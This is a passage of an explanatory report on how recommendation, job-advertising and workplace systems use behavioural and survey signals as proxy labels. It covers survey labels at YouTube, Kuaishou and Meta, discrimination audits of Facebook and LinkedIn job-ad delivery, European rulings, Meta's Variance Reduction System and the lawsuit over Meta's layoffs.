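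Such demotions don't always reduce engagement. When YouTube demoted salacious and tabloid-style videos, watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a 2018 note that people engage more with posts close to the limit of what Facebook allows, even when they later say they don't like them (quoted in *Better Feeds*, Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). The two companies measured different actions on different kinds of content, so both could be right. YouTube's result also took longer to emerge than the one or two weeks many companies spend testing a change.

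YouTube currently says its system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. It lists survey responses alongside viewing, searches, likes, comments and "not interested" feedback. YouTube has therefore added survey answers to the behavioural labels rather than replacing them, and outsiders can't tell how much weight it gives the survey answers.

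### How a survey label works

A company with billions of views can't ask about each one, so it builds a survey label in three steps:

1. It asks a small sample of people about items they have just seen.
2. It trains a model to predict their answers from what it knows about the person, the item and the person's behaviour.
3. It applies the model to everyone and uses the predicted answers in the ranking score.

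YouTube keeps some survey answers out of training and compares them with the model's predictions. This measures the model's error in predicting survey answers. It doesn't measure how well the answers reflect what viewers want, because the held-back answers have the same faults as those used in training.

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, gets fewer than one survey answer per 10,000 views. It asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" and offers the answers "satisfied", "dissatisfied" and "uncertain". Its engineers report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the question appears on about 0.5% of views and that fewer than 2% of people who see it click on it.

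Survey answers are so few that, in ordinary training, they would barely affect a model that also learns from every click and pause. Kuaishou's engineers therefore gave the answers their own small set of parameters. They then trained the main model to rank videos people had called satisfying above those they had called unsatisfying. This improved the company's satisfaction measures in live tests.

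People who answer surveys differ from people who ignore them. *Unbiased Survey Modeling* (USM, 2024) reports this difference in its own surveys and corrects for it with *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives more weight to answers from people who rarely respond.

Suppose a platform asks 1,000 enthusiasts and 1,000 casual viewers whether they liked a video (invented figures). Among the enthusiasts, 100 answer and 90 say yes. Among the casual viewers, 20 answer and 8 say yes. The raw result is 98 yeses out of 120 answers, or 82%. But each enthusiast who answered stands for 10 people, and each casual viewer who answered stands for 50. The corrected result is (90 × 10 + 8 × 50) ÷ 2,000 = 65%.

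*Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of weighting at Google. It helped where few people respond and did no harm elsewhere, and ranking by the corrected predictions raised satisfaction in live experiments. But the method can only correct for differences that the company records. If bored casual viewers ignore the question and amused ones answer it, the 8 out of 20 is too high, and weighting doesn't change it.

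The timing of the question also affects who answers. Kuaishou asks only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, to make sure they have seen enough to judge. As a result, it never asks people who disliked a video so much that they left at once.

Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms had at least one survey model whose predictions correlated with long-term retention, but that other surveys showed no such correlation. The result depended on the wording of the question and the definition of retention. Questions about satisfaction and questions about lasting interests also measure different things, since someone can be satisfied with a funny clip and have no interest in its subject.

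As mentioned earlier, one platform's predicted survey answers had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so the predictions accounted for only about 4% of the variation in those answers (0.2² = 0.04). Some of the rest is noise, since a person might rate the same video differently on another day. But some may be the information the company wanted. If people who regret a video and people who enjoy it leave identical records, a model trained on those records has to give them the same score.

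Kuaishou's engineers checked their survey against behaviour. When people said they were dissatisfied with a video, their behaviour towards it was less positive than their own average, and when they said they were satisfied, it was more positive. This is evidence of convergent validity, and it suggests that people weren't answering at random. But the company introduced the survey because behaviour is a noisy and biased measure of satisfaction. The survey is therefore most useful where the two disagree, and this check can't show which is right when they do.

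### Retentive Relevance at Meta

Meta has published the most detailed account of a survey label. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) asked users of a large video feed how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just been shown. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Unlike Kuaishou, they also asked about videos people had skipped, and they weighted the answers to correct for who responded.

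Other users answered one of two questions: "Was this video worth your time?" or "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The researchers then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would come back the next day. Their baseline model already used 28 days of past engagement, that day's activity and the person's reactions to the video.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
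|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Baseline + likelihood of returning | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseline + worth your time | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline + matches interests | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning made a significant difference. An improvement of five percentage points is large for one answer about one video.

Bakhshi and colleagues next trained a model to predict the answer for any user and video. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive and the two "unlikely" answers as negative, and left out neutral answers. The ranking system then adjusted a video's score only when the model was fairly confident:

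- If the predicted probability of a positive answer was above 0.76, the video received a fixed bonus. About 80% of such predictions were correct.
- If it was below 0.38, the video received a penalty that grew as the probability fell. The target here was 60% correct, so about four in ten of the demotions would fall on videos the user would have rated positively.
- Between those thresholds, the score stayed the same.

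The researchers compared this system with the existing one for 14 days.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Visits per user | +0.030% (± 0.026) |
| Like rate | +0.169% (± 0.100) |
| Skip rate | −0.188% (± 0.085) |
| Reported content | −1.36% (± 0.11) |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% (± 1.3) |

(The paper also calls these changes percentage points, but visits per user is not a percentage, so they are presumably relative changes.)

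Visits rose by 3 in every 10,000, which is barely more than the margin of error. Reports and "not interested" feedback fell by much more, and these falls are better evidence that people liked the new feed, because both kinds of feedback are explicit complaints about particular posts.

The survey has a more basic limitation as a measure of value, because people can keep returning to a product that serves them worse, as in the example that mixed a good feed with a bad one. Meta asked people whether they would return, judged the question by whether they did, and then treated more visits as its main sign of success. A person who opens the app every night and regrets it could truthfully say they were "very likely" to return.

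Bakhshi and colleagues treat the failure of "worth your time" to predict next-day return as a reason to prefer their own question. The failure could equally mean that next-day return is a poor measure of whether a video was worth watching. A company that chooses survey questions by how well they predict retention will tend to reject the ones that measure something else.

Jonathan Stray, a researcher at Berkeley, makes a reasonable case for paying attention to long-term retention. He argued in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that people who return to a product for months or years are probably getting something out of it. Meta's evidence covers a much shorter time, and Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't establish any longer-run effect on value to users.

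### Estimating value from one trusted signal

A company can also try to estimate what people value without asking them. The 2020 study of Twitter notifications by Milli and colleagues treated value as a *latent variable*, a quantity that nobody observes directly but that influences what people do. Their method requires one action, the *anchor*, whose relation to value the researchers already know. They chose the "See less often" button and assumed that people never press it on a notification they value:

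P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0

Here V = 1 means the person values the notification, and A = 1 means they pressed the button. The following simplified example, with invented figures, shows how this assumption lets us infer what other actions mean.

1. An algorithm sends 10,000 notifications. The researchers assume that people value half of them, which leaves 5,000 unvalued.
2. Twitter also sends some notifications at random, and the researchers assume that nobody values those. People click on 28% of them. If they click on unvalued notifications from the algorithm at the same rate, they click on 1,400 of the 5,000.
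3. People click on 4,000 of the algorithm's notifications in total, and press "See less often" on 56 of those. All 56 must be unvalued. So people press the button on 56 ÷ 1,400 = 4% of the unvalued notifications they click on.
4. People reply to 800 of the notifications they clicked on, and press the button on 2 of these. At a rate of 4%, 2 presses imply 50 unvalued notifications. The other 750, or 94%, must be valued.

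The example also shows why the study's results depended heavily on its diagram of which actions lead to others. Suppose people pressed the button 100 times in total. A model that ignored the link between clicking and pressing would use a single rate of 100 ÷ 5,000 = 2%. From the 56 presses, it would then estimate that 2,800 of the 4,000 clicked notifications were unvalued, and a click would look like evidence of dislike. With the link included, the estimate is only 1,400.

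The data is easy to get because every user provides it, and the method replaces weights that engineers would otherwise choose by hand. But step 4 assumes that people who reply to a notification they don't value press "See less often" as readily as people who only click on it. Someone who enjoys winning arguments, or can't resist them, may reply angrily and never press the button, and the model would count that reply as a sign of value. X later found that angry replies were filling its feed with posts designed to provoke them.

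Milli and colleagues chose not to report whether their measure increased engagement, because a measure of value that differs from engagement can't be judged that way. They recommended comparing it with survey answers instead, but didn't do so in the study.

### Letting users set the target

In surveys about single posts, the company still chooses the questions. Other researchers have let users state what they want from the whole feed. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Farnaz Jahanbakhsh, Dora Zhao and colleagues built a system that ranks posts from X by the 19 basic values that Epstein and colleagues measured. A language model labels each post for these values, and the system adds up the labels using weights from the user.

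In the first experiment, 141 people completed a questionnaire about their values. They then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts and tried to pick the one that contained more of a value they had rated highly. They chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their accuracy was 90% for caring but 47% for avoiding upsetting other people.

In the second, 250 people used sliders to raise or lower values. Those who changed one slider later recognised their own feed 73% of the time, compared with 62% for those who changed more than one. Among the 47 people allowed to adjust all 19 sliders, the chosen order had an average rank correlation of 0.06 with X's order. The two feeds placed any given pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, barely more often than chance.

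This shows that the controls work and that X's ranking doesn't follow the values people select, but it doesn't show that people would be happier with the new feed. The researchers asked participants to recognise their feed, not to say which one they would rather use, and each person took part in a single session. Randomly ordered posts would also have had a correlation near zero with X's feed.

People also have to remember to use such controls. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested a browser extension that prompts people to set preferences for YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. The extension detects possible mismatches, such as when someone watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, and suggests a preference to add. It then adjusts the feed by simulating the behaviour of a person with those preferences, and by inserting and removing videos itself.

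Fifteen people used the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight used the full version, and the other seven used a version that made them open a separate page to change their preferences or update the feed.

| | Compass | Manual version |
|---|---|---|
| Videos matching what users had asked to see more of | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watch time spent on those videos | 58.7% | 21.0% |
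| Changes to existing preferences, per person | 11.5 | 0.14 |

One person with the manual version forgot it existed. This supports the conclusion from Shirali's model that a platform can't assume users are satisfied because they say nothing. Compass also removes much of the burden of steering, because users no longer have to refuse videos they would enjoy to teach the algorithm.

The study was small, and the researchers recruited participants through personal connections at a university. They describe the results as suggestive. Compass also ran its simulations about 21 times per person, compared with 6 in the manual version, so the better match may be due more to extra steering than to extra reflection. Compass did not significantly change how much people saw of the content they wanted to avoid.

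### Stated interests and news reading

A list of interests can miss much of what determines a person's clicks. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, studied six months of records from a mobile news app whose users choose their preferred categories. Among 698 users, the category they clicked on most was one of their stated interests in 77% of cases. When Park compared each user's clicks with somebody else's list, the figure was still 62%, because many people choose the same popular categories.

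Park also compared each person's stated interests with the three categories they clicked on most, using the *Jaccard index*. This divides the number of categories on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, compared with 0.16 for shuffled lists, so stated interests contain some information about what people read, but not all of it.

The index makes the mismatch look larger than it is. A person who lists ten interests, including all three of their most-read categories, scores only 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3. Many users also clicked on very little, and the average rose to 0.30 among those with at least five clicks.

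The remaining mismatch doesn't show that the stated interests are wrong. About 65% of clicks came from headline sections, where an editor's choice or a major event can attract readers with no lasting interest in the subject. Users who opened a category section chose articles closer to their profiles. But few people could list in advance every subject they will want to read about, so a feed built only from their list would leave out news they would be glad to see. Park concludes that neither clicks nor stated interests can substitute for the other.

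### Proposals for long-term value

*Better Feeds* is by 16 researchers and former platform staff convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. They want platforms to aim for "long-term user value", meaning what people want from a product when they think about it and look ahead. They reject the idea that platforms must choose between today's feeds and chronological ones, and say chronological feeds reward spam.

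A companion note, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), ranks the evidence a company could use, starting with preferences that users set through controls. Where a company lacks these, it can use the accounts people follow, survey answers, or predictions based on those answers, but not engagement alone.

Followed accounts are weaker evidence than this order suggests, because a feed's algorithm can change whom people follow, as Gauthier and co-authors found on X.

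Moehring and colleagues propose three sets of rules:

- **Disclosure.** Platforms would publish the data and weights in their ranking systems, their measures of long-term value, and the measures by which they judge the teams that build the systems.
- **Choice and defaults.** Users could choose between ranking systems, at least one of which must aim for long-term value. Minors would have such a system by default, or a feed that isn't personalised if the company knows too little about what benefits them.
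- **Long experiments.** Platforms would exempt some users from design changes for at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them.

These rules address the label more directly than California's SB 976, which restricts the use of personal data in children's feeds regardless of what the system predicts. Disclosure would have revealed, years before Facebook's documents leaked, the weight the company gave to angry reactions. Publishing the measures used to judge teams also matters, because staff rewarded for visits have a reason to choose survey questions that predict visits.

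Each company would choose its own measure of long-term value, which weakens the standard. Meta could adopt its question about returning, which users answer explicitly, and say that its feed complied. A 12-month experiment that counted visits would then repeat the problem of the 14-day one over a longer period. As a check that doesn't depend on the company's choice, the Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests outside surveys that ask people whether they regret the time they spent on the platform or feel they have lost control of it.

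## Jobs: clicks, replies and activity logs read as interest and ability

Recruitment also depends on behavioural labels. Advertising platforms predict who will click on a vacancy, candidate search engines predict who will answer a recruiter's message, and some employers log what their staff do on a computer. Mistakes here can do more harm than a badly chosen video, because someone who never sees a vacancy can't apply for it and usually never learns that it existed.

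### How an advertising auction chooses an audience

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, a budget and an objective, such as clicks. Whenever someone in that audience opens the app and there is room for an advertisement, Meta runs an automatic auction among all the ads aimed at that person. In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues give the formula that determines the winner:

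total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that this person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on the ad. The auction uses it much as a feed's ranking score uses predicted actions, except that the auction multiplies it by the bid. Meta usually sets the bids itself, within the advertiser's budget, and doesn't tell the advertiser the amounts.

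Suppose an employer advertises a warehouse job to 2,000 men and 2,000 women and bids $2 per click. Men who see the ad click 3% of the time and women 2% of the time, and the model predicts both rates correctly (all figures are invented). If we ignore the quality score, showing the ad to a man is worth 6 cents and showing it to a woman is worth 4 cents. The strongest competing ad is worth between 3 and 7 cents, with every value in that range equally likely.

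| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the job ad in the auction | 6 cents | 4 cents |
| Auctions it wins | 75% | 25% |
| People who see it | 1,500 | 500 |
| People who would click if they saw it | 60 | 40 |
| People who would click but never see it | 15 | 30 |

Women make up 40% of the people who would click on the ad but only 25% of its audience, even though the employer aimed it at everyone. Three quarters of the interested women never see it. The auction has turned a modest difference between two averages into a large difference in who hears about the job.

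Prices can also skew an audience. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, ran one ad with daily budgets ranging from $1 to $50. Its audience was over 55% men at very low budgets and under 45% men at high ones. This fits an earlier hypothesis that advertisers compete harder to reach women, so a low-budget campaign loses more of the auctions to show them ads.

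### Eleven jobs, one audience

To isolate the effect of an ad's content, Ali and colleagues ran ads for different jobs at the same time, with the same budget and target audience, so that each ad faced the same competition. They advertised 11 types of job, from lumberjack to doctor, and made five versions of each ad. Four showed a Black or white man or woman, and the fifth showed no people. All the ads linked to real job listings, and the researchers asked Facebook to optimise for clicks.

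Facebook reports the sex of an ad's audience but not their race, so the researchers used voter records from North Carolina, which include race. They uploaded lists of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others, then inferred each viewer's race from their location. About 10% of views came from outside the chosen areas, so the researchers couldn't classify them.

The five lumber ads reached an audience that was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for the janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 85% female for supermarket cashier ads and 75% Black for taxi driver ads.

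Facebook's software apparently classified the images in ads and predicted who would respond before anyone did, so men's clicks on the first few lumber ads are unlikely to explain the whole skew. In other experiments in the study, Ali and colleagues took photographs that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that viewers saw a white square but the image data was still in the file. When they aimed these ads at all adults in the United States, the audience was 58% men for the "masculine" images and 44% men for the "feminine" ones, even though viewers couldn't see any difference between them.

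Facebook said it aimed to show people "the ads that are most pertinent to them", which is a fair description of what its system does for some products. When the researchers advertised lists of the year's best albums, the audience was 80% white for the country music ad and 13% white for the hip-hop ad. If tastes differ on average between groups, the system may have been finding fans, and people who didn't see an ad lost very little. A job ad delivered in the same way keeps information about work from people who might want it, because similar people have tended not to click.

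The study doesn't show how job ads in general reach people, because it covered a small set written by the researchers. Fewer women than men have experience of forestry, so an algorithm that looked for qualified lumberjacks would also find mostly men, which Facebook could offer as a defence.

### Similar jobs at different companies

Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) tested that defence in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*. US law allows advertisers to aim job ads at qualified people but not at one sex. The researchers therefore chose pairs of vacancies that required similar qualifications but were at companies or in industries with different shares of women.

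| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's: 2% of drivers | Instacart: over 50% of drivers |
| Software engineer | Nvidia: 19% of all staff | Netflix: 35% of technical staff |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive: 17.9% in car dealerships | Reeds Jewelers: 62% in jewellery shops |

People who can deliver pizza can probably also deliver groceries, so if the platform selected people only by their qualifications, the two ads in a pair should reach about the same proportion of women. In February 2021, the researchers ran each pair at the same time on Facebook and LinkedIn, and repeated the test with three audiences. They used neutral pictures, such as a company's logo, and asked both platforms to find people likely to act on the ad.

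On Facebook, all nine tests showed a statistically significant difference that matched the gender skew of the existing workforce. The Domino's ad reached a higher share of men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached a higher share of women than the Nvidia ad. On LinkedIn, eight of the nine tests showed no significant difference, and the ninth only just passed the threshold for significance.

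Imana and colleagues then asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible, whether or not they were likely to respond. The differences shrank but were still statistically significant in seven of the nine tests. An employer may therefore reduce the skew by asking for viewers instead of applicants, but can't remove it that way.

The evidence that LinkedIn's ads had no skew is weaker than the evidence that Facebook's did. The paper gives the counts for one of the LinkedIn audiences. Among viewers whose sex the researchers could infer, women were 232 of the 426 who saw the Instacart ad (54.5%) and 233 of the 474 who saw the Domino's ad (49.2%). That is a difference of 5.3 percentage points in the expected direction. The test statistic is:

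Z = (0.545 − 0.492) / √(0.517 × 0.483 × (1/426 + 1/474)) = 1.6

Here 0.517 is the share of women in the two audiences combined. The result is below 1.96, the usual threshold for significance, but with a sample this size the true difference could still be as large as about 12 points. The software engineering ads in the same audience differed by less than one point, and the sales ads differed by six points in the opposite direction, so there was no consistent pattern. LinkedIn also uses predicted engagement in its auctions. If its ads really were less skewed, then predicting engagement doesn't have to produce a skew as large as Facebook's.

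The study doesn't rule out that the Facebook audiences partly reflect what people want. People with similar qualifications can have different interests, and women might on average prefer delivering groceries to delivering pizza. But Facebook's records are poor evidence of such a preference because of the selective labels problem. If the system rarely shows women the Domino's ad, it collects few records of women who would have clicked on it. An average difference in interest is also weak evidence of what a particular woman who needs a job wants.

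### Rulings in the Netherlands and France

Global Witness, a campaign organisation, ran a simpler test in the United Kingdom in 2021. It advertised real vacancies to adults of both sexes and asked Facebook to optimise for clicks. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the ad for pilots. Women made up 95% of those who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the ad for psychologists. The group later ran similar tests in other countries, including the Netherlands and France.

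Imana and colleagues had controlled for qualifications, but these tests did not. Most mechanics are men, so some of the 96% could reflect experience. This difference in method mattered less in Europe because of how discrimination law there assigns the burden of proof.

In the Netherlands, the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a women's rights group, and Global Witness brought a complaint together, according to the legal site MediaLaws. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on it on 18 February 2025. According to a summary by the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira, the Institute reasoned that showing job ads on Facebook is a "service" under Dutch equal treatment law, so Meta's Irish subsidiary, which provides the service, must not discriminate by gender in showing them. The Institute also accepted that Global Witness's research established a presumption of *indirect discrimination*, in which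 an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage without adequate justification.

Once such a presumption exists, the company has to disprove it or justify the practice. The Institute concluded that Meta had discriminated unlawfully. CNN's Carlotta Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* that the Institute found the algorithm reinforced stereotypes by showing "typically female professions" mainly to women, and that Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

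France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, similarly found on 10 October 2025 that the system treats Facebook users differently because of their gender. The decision followed a complaint from Global Witness and French women's groups, and it gave Meta three months to report what it would do to make job ads non-discriminatory. Meta replied, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to a report carried by NDTV.

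Neither body can force Meta to change its system, because the Dutch Institute's opinions are not legally binding and the French watchdog only made recommendations. But their reasoning fits the problem better than a rule about which audiences advertisers can choose, because they looked at who saw the ads. Facebook had already agreed, in a 2019 settlement in the United States, to stop advertisers from choosing the age or gender of the audience for job, housing and credit ads. Even with that restriction, the auction can still produce an audience that is nearly all men.

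The rulings don't establish why the audiences were skewed. Competition for women's attention, predicted clicks and differences in qualifications could all have contributed, and a presumption of discrimination doesn't require separating them. The rulings are therefore weaker evidence about the proxy label than the American experiments, even though they put more responsibility on the company. The closest US equivalent to indirect discrimination is disparate impact, the kind of liability that HHS removed from its Title VI regulations in July 2026.

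### Meta's American settlement

The US Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc* describes a settlement that a court approved on 27 June 2022. The government had accused Meta of discriminating in the delivery of housing ads. Meta agreed to build a Variance Reduction System, and the parties later agreed on numerical targets, with court oversight until 27 June 2026. Meta also volunteered to apply the system to employment and credit ads, as Mitra Ebadolahi explains in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (2025), from the non-profit Upturn.

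The system compares two distributions. The *eligible ratio* is a group's share of all the ads that Meta recently showed to the target audience. The *delivery ratio* is the group's share of the times that Meta showed this particular ad. The variance is half the sum of the differences between them:

variance = ½ Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

In the warehouse example, if men and women each have an eligible ratio of 50%, delivery ratios of 75% and 25% give a variance of ½ × (0.25 + 0.25) = 25%. For housing ads shown at least 1,000 times, the settlement required a variance of 10% or less for 91.7% of ads by gender and 81% by estimated race.

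When an ad's variance is too high, the system adjusts the bids. There are two ways to fix the warehouse ad:

- Raise the bid for women to $3. The ad is then worth 3 × 0.02 = 6 cents for women as well as men, and 1,500 of each see it.
- Lower the bid for men to $1.33. The ad is then worth about 4 cents for everyone, and 500 of each see it.

Both reduce the variance to zero. But lowering the bid for men means 1,000 fewer men see the vacancy, while the number of women who see it stays the same. Lawyers and philosophers call this *levelling down*, and the settlement doesn't forbid it.

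Imana and colleagues tested the real system in their 2025 audit. They ran each ad twice and declared one copy as a housing ad, which switches the system on. The ads were for products such as golf, insurance and university courses, because Meta requires advertisers to declare real housing ads. Across 36 pairs, the system met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs used to measure variance by race, the variance was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it.

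But with the system on, each ad reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching a person rose by 12%. There was also levelling down in four of the six tests of an ad for a hair product, which Facebook would otherwise have shown mostly to Black women. In those four tests, both of the groups compared saw less of the ad.

The targets also count how often Meta shows an ad, not how many people see it. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have a balanced delivery ratio. Large campaigns could also be left out, because every ad counts equally towards the target. Imana and colleagues calculated from a sample of political ads that a company could exclude 79% of impressions by exempting the largest 19% of ads. They had no evidence that Meta does this.

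The voluntary version used for job ads seems weaker than the version used for housing ads. When the researchers declared the hair product ad as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of the audience was Black. When they declared it as an employment or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%, close to the 60% to 65% without any declaration. They tested only one ad this way, with three audiences, so the exact difference is uncertain. The settlement sets no targets for job ads, and Meta hasn't published any of its own.

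The VRS also keeps the proxy label. The auction still predicts clicks, and the VRS then changes the bids to offset one of the consequences. Within each group, the ad still goes first to the people most likely to click. A woman whose browsing doesn't resemble that of past applicants may be no more likely to see the vacancy than before.

Imana and colleagues explored a different correction, which divides an ad's budget between groups. Compared with the VRS, it reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less. Ebadolahi recommends that platforms ask people whether they want ads about economic opportunities and act on the answers, instead of estimating relevance themselves. This comes closer to changing the label, because a woman could ask to see warehouse jobs even if she had never clicked on one.

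### Candidates who answer recruiters

LinkedIn also sells a search tool to recruiters. A recruiter enters a job title, skills and a location, and the software ranks the matching members. *Talent Search and Recommendation Systems at LinkedIn* (2018), by Sahin Cem Geyik and colleagues at the company, describes the system and explains that a good result requires interest on both sides, because an ideal candidate who doesn't want to change jobs is no use to the recruiter.

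Their main label was therefore an "InMail accept". InMail is LinkedIn's messaging service for contacting strangers, and an accept means that a recruiter wrote to a candidate and the candidate responded positively. Geyik and colleagues judged a ranking by the fraction of the top candidates who received such a message and accepted it. For a candidate who appears in the results, the probability has two parts:

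P(accept) = P(recruiter sends a message) × P(candidate accepts it)

Neither factor measures whether the candidate could do the work. The first reflects a recruiter's judgement of the candidate's fitness for the job, made from a profile before an interview. The second reflects the candidate's willingness to talk, which depends on their current job, how often they check LinkedIn, how many other recruiters have written to them and how well this recruiter writes.

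Suppose that a search finds two kinds of engineer (invented figures).

| Per 100 appearances in the results | Settled specialists | Active job seekers |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter sends a message | 60 | 50 |
| Candidate accepts | 6 | 20 |
| Share who would do the job well | 80% | 40% |
| Accepted messages from people who would do it well | 4.8 | 8 |

A perfect predictor of InMail accepts scores the job seekers more than three times as high as the specialists, although the specialists are twice as likely to do the job well. The ranking is still right in this case for a recruiter deciding whom to contact, because an hour spent writing to job seekers produces more conversations with capable people. If fewer than 24% of the job seekers would do the job well, the ranking would be wrong for that purpose too, but the message log would be the same.

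The label is therefore reasonable for deciding who to write to first, but poor for judging ability. A hiring manager who sees a ranked list of engineers may still read it as a list of the best engineers. Hospitals made the same mistake when they used predicted spending to find the patients with the greatest need.

LinkedIn has practical reasons to accept the gap. Hires are much rarer than replies and happen weeks later, often outside the platform, and only the employer learns how well a new hire performs. Even if employers shared their performance reviews, the data would cover only the people they hired. If the software ranks a candidate on page 20, there is no evidence of how a recruiter or employer would have judged them.

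Willingness to respond can also differ between groups. Sheridan Wall and Hilke Schellmann reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021 that LinkedIn had found bias in algorithms that ranked candidates partly by how likely they were to apply for a job or respond to a recruiter. The system referred more men than women for open roles because men often sought new opportunities more aggressively. An employer reading the results could easily have mistaken this behaviour for greater suitability.

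LinkedIn remedied this by reordering the results. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), Geyik, Stuart Ambler and Krishnaram Kenthapadi describe a step that adjusts the top results so that the share of each gender matches its share of the candidates who meet the search criteria. In a live test, this nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results without harming the company's business measures, and LinkedIn introduced the system for all users of its recruiting tool.

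That is a better outcome than in the Meta audit, since balance didn't reduce the number of successful contacts. But like the VRS, the method corrects each group's share and keeps the original scores within the group. A capable woman who rarely opens LinkedIn still ranks below other women who reply promptly. The papers are several years old, and LinkedIn may now combine its predictions differently.

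### The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs

Employees produce far more data for their employer than job applicants do. In July 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company in federal court in California, alleging that it had used such data to choose whom to dismiss. Meta had said in May that it would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, and the 26 were among them.

In the lawsuit described by Ortutay and Olson (2026) in *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*, employees allege that Meta chose whom to lay off using internal AI systems, records of keystrokes and other activity, algorithmically assisted performance rankings, and dashboards of each person's use of AI tokens, the small units of text by which companies meter AI use. They argue that a person on medical or family leave can't accumulate many of these scores "by design", and that Meta made no allowance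 for this. As a result, they say, Meta disproportionately selected people who had taken legally protected leave.

All 26 had taken protected leave, including eight women who had taken maternity or pregnancy-related leave and four men who had taken parental leave. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff alleges that a score for adopting AI tools fell after leave because the system treated the absence as a gap.

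Invented figures can illustrate the alleged error. Over 26 weeks, one employee completes 10 tasks a week but takes 12 weeks of leave, for a total of 14 × 10 = 140. A colleague completes 8 tasks a week without a break, for a total of 26 × 8 = 208. A ranking by total output puts the slower worker ahead. Dividing each total by the weeks worked shows that the first employee is faster, at 10 tasks a week compared with 8.

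But the division wouldn't turn activity into a measure of ability. A programmer who finds a ten-line solution may type less and use fewer AI tokens than one who writes a hundred lines. Outlook Business' *Meta To Proceed With Layoffs Despite AI Bias Claims* reports that the alleged scoring system also tracked screen activity, emails and browsing history. Those records might help detect someone who has stopped working, but they contain little about the quality of anyone's work. Counting AI tokens also lets employees raise their score by using the tools more, whether or not this helps.

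In a statement quoted by Ortutay and Olson, Meta called the allegations baseless and said people, not AI, made the decisions. According to Holland & Hart, Meta says its business leaders used documented, neutral criteria. This would fully answer the allegations only if those leaders didn't rely on the disputed scores. In the hospital study, doctors made the final decision for most patients but corrected little of the disparity in the algorithm's scores.

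On 17 July the judge, William Orrick, refused to stop the layoffs, which were due to begin on 22 July. He found that the group hadn't shown losing their jobs would cause irreparable harm, which an emergency order requires. He also wrote that they had established at least "serious questions going to the merits", according to Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination*. That phrase means the claims deserve investigation, which is a weaker finding than that they are probably true.

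Orrick treated four employees on work visas separately, because they might have as little as 60 days to find a new sponsor. He ordered Meta to explain by 23 July why it had chosen each of them, according to Outlook Business' *H-1B Employees Sue Meta, Cite Deportation Risk After AI-Driven Layoffs*.

At a hearing a month later, on 24 August, the judge was more sceptical. He said the employees were unlikely to win a longer-lasting order to preserve their jobs and benefits, because the evidence so far hadn't persuaded him that their claims would probably succeed (Amy Miller, 2026, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*).

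No court has found that Meta used activity scores to choose people for dismissal, that the scores counted leave against anyone, or that people who took leave were more likely to lose their jobs. The number of plaintiffs can't establish that leave-takers were more likely to be laid off. If 6% of Meta's staff had taken protected leave (an invented figure), a layoff that ignored leave would still have included about 480 of them among the 8,000. The employees would need to show that leave-takers made up a clearly larger share of the people laid off than of the workforce. To connect the difference to the scores, they would also need to know which scores the managers saw and how they used them.

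Meta has most of that information, and the public may never see it. The employees had signed agreements to settle disputes in private arbitration, so an arbitrator will probably decide each case individually. An analysis of the lawsuit published by Euronext contrasts this with a discrimination case against Workday, which makes hiring software. That case can continue in open court because Workday has no arbitration agreements with the people who apply for jobs with its customers. Workday denies the allegations. Orrick said the Meta employees could use arbitration to pursue their request for an independent audit of the layoff decisions.

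## Chat assistants: user approval as a label for a good answer

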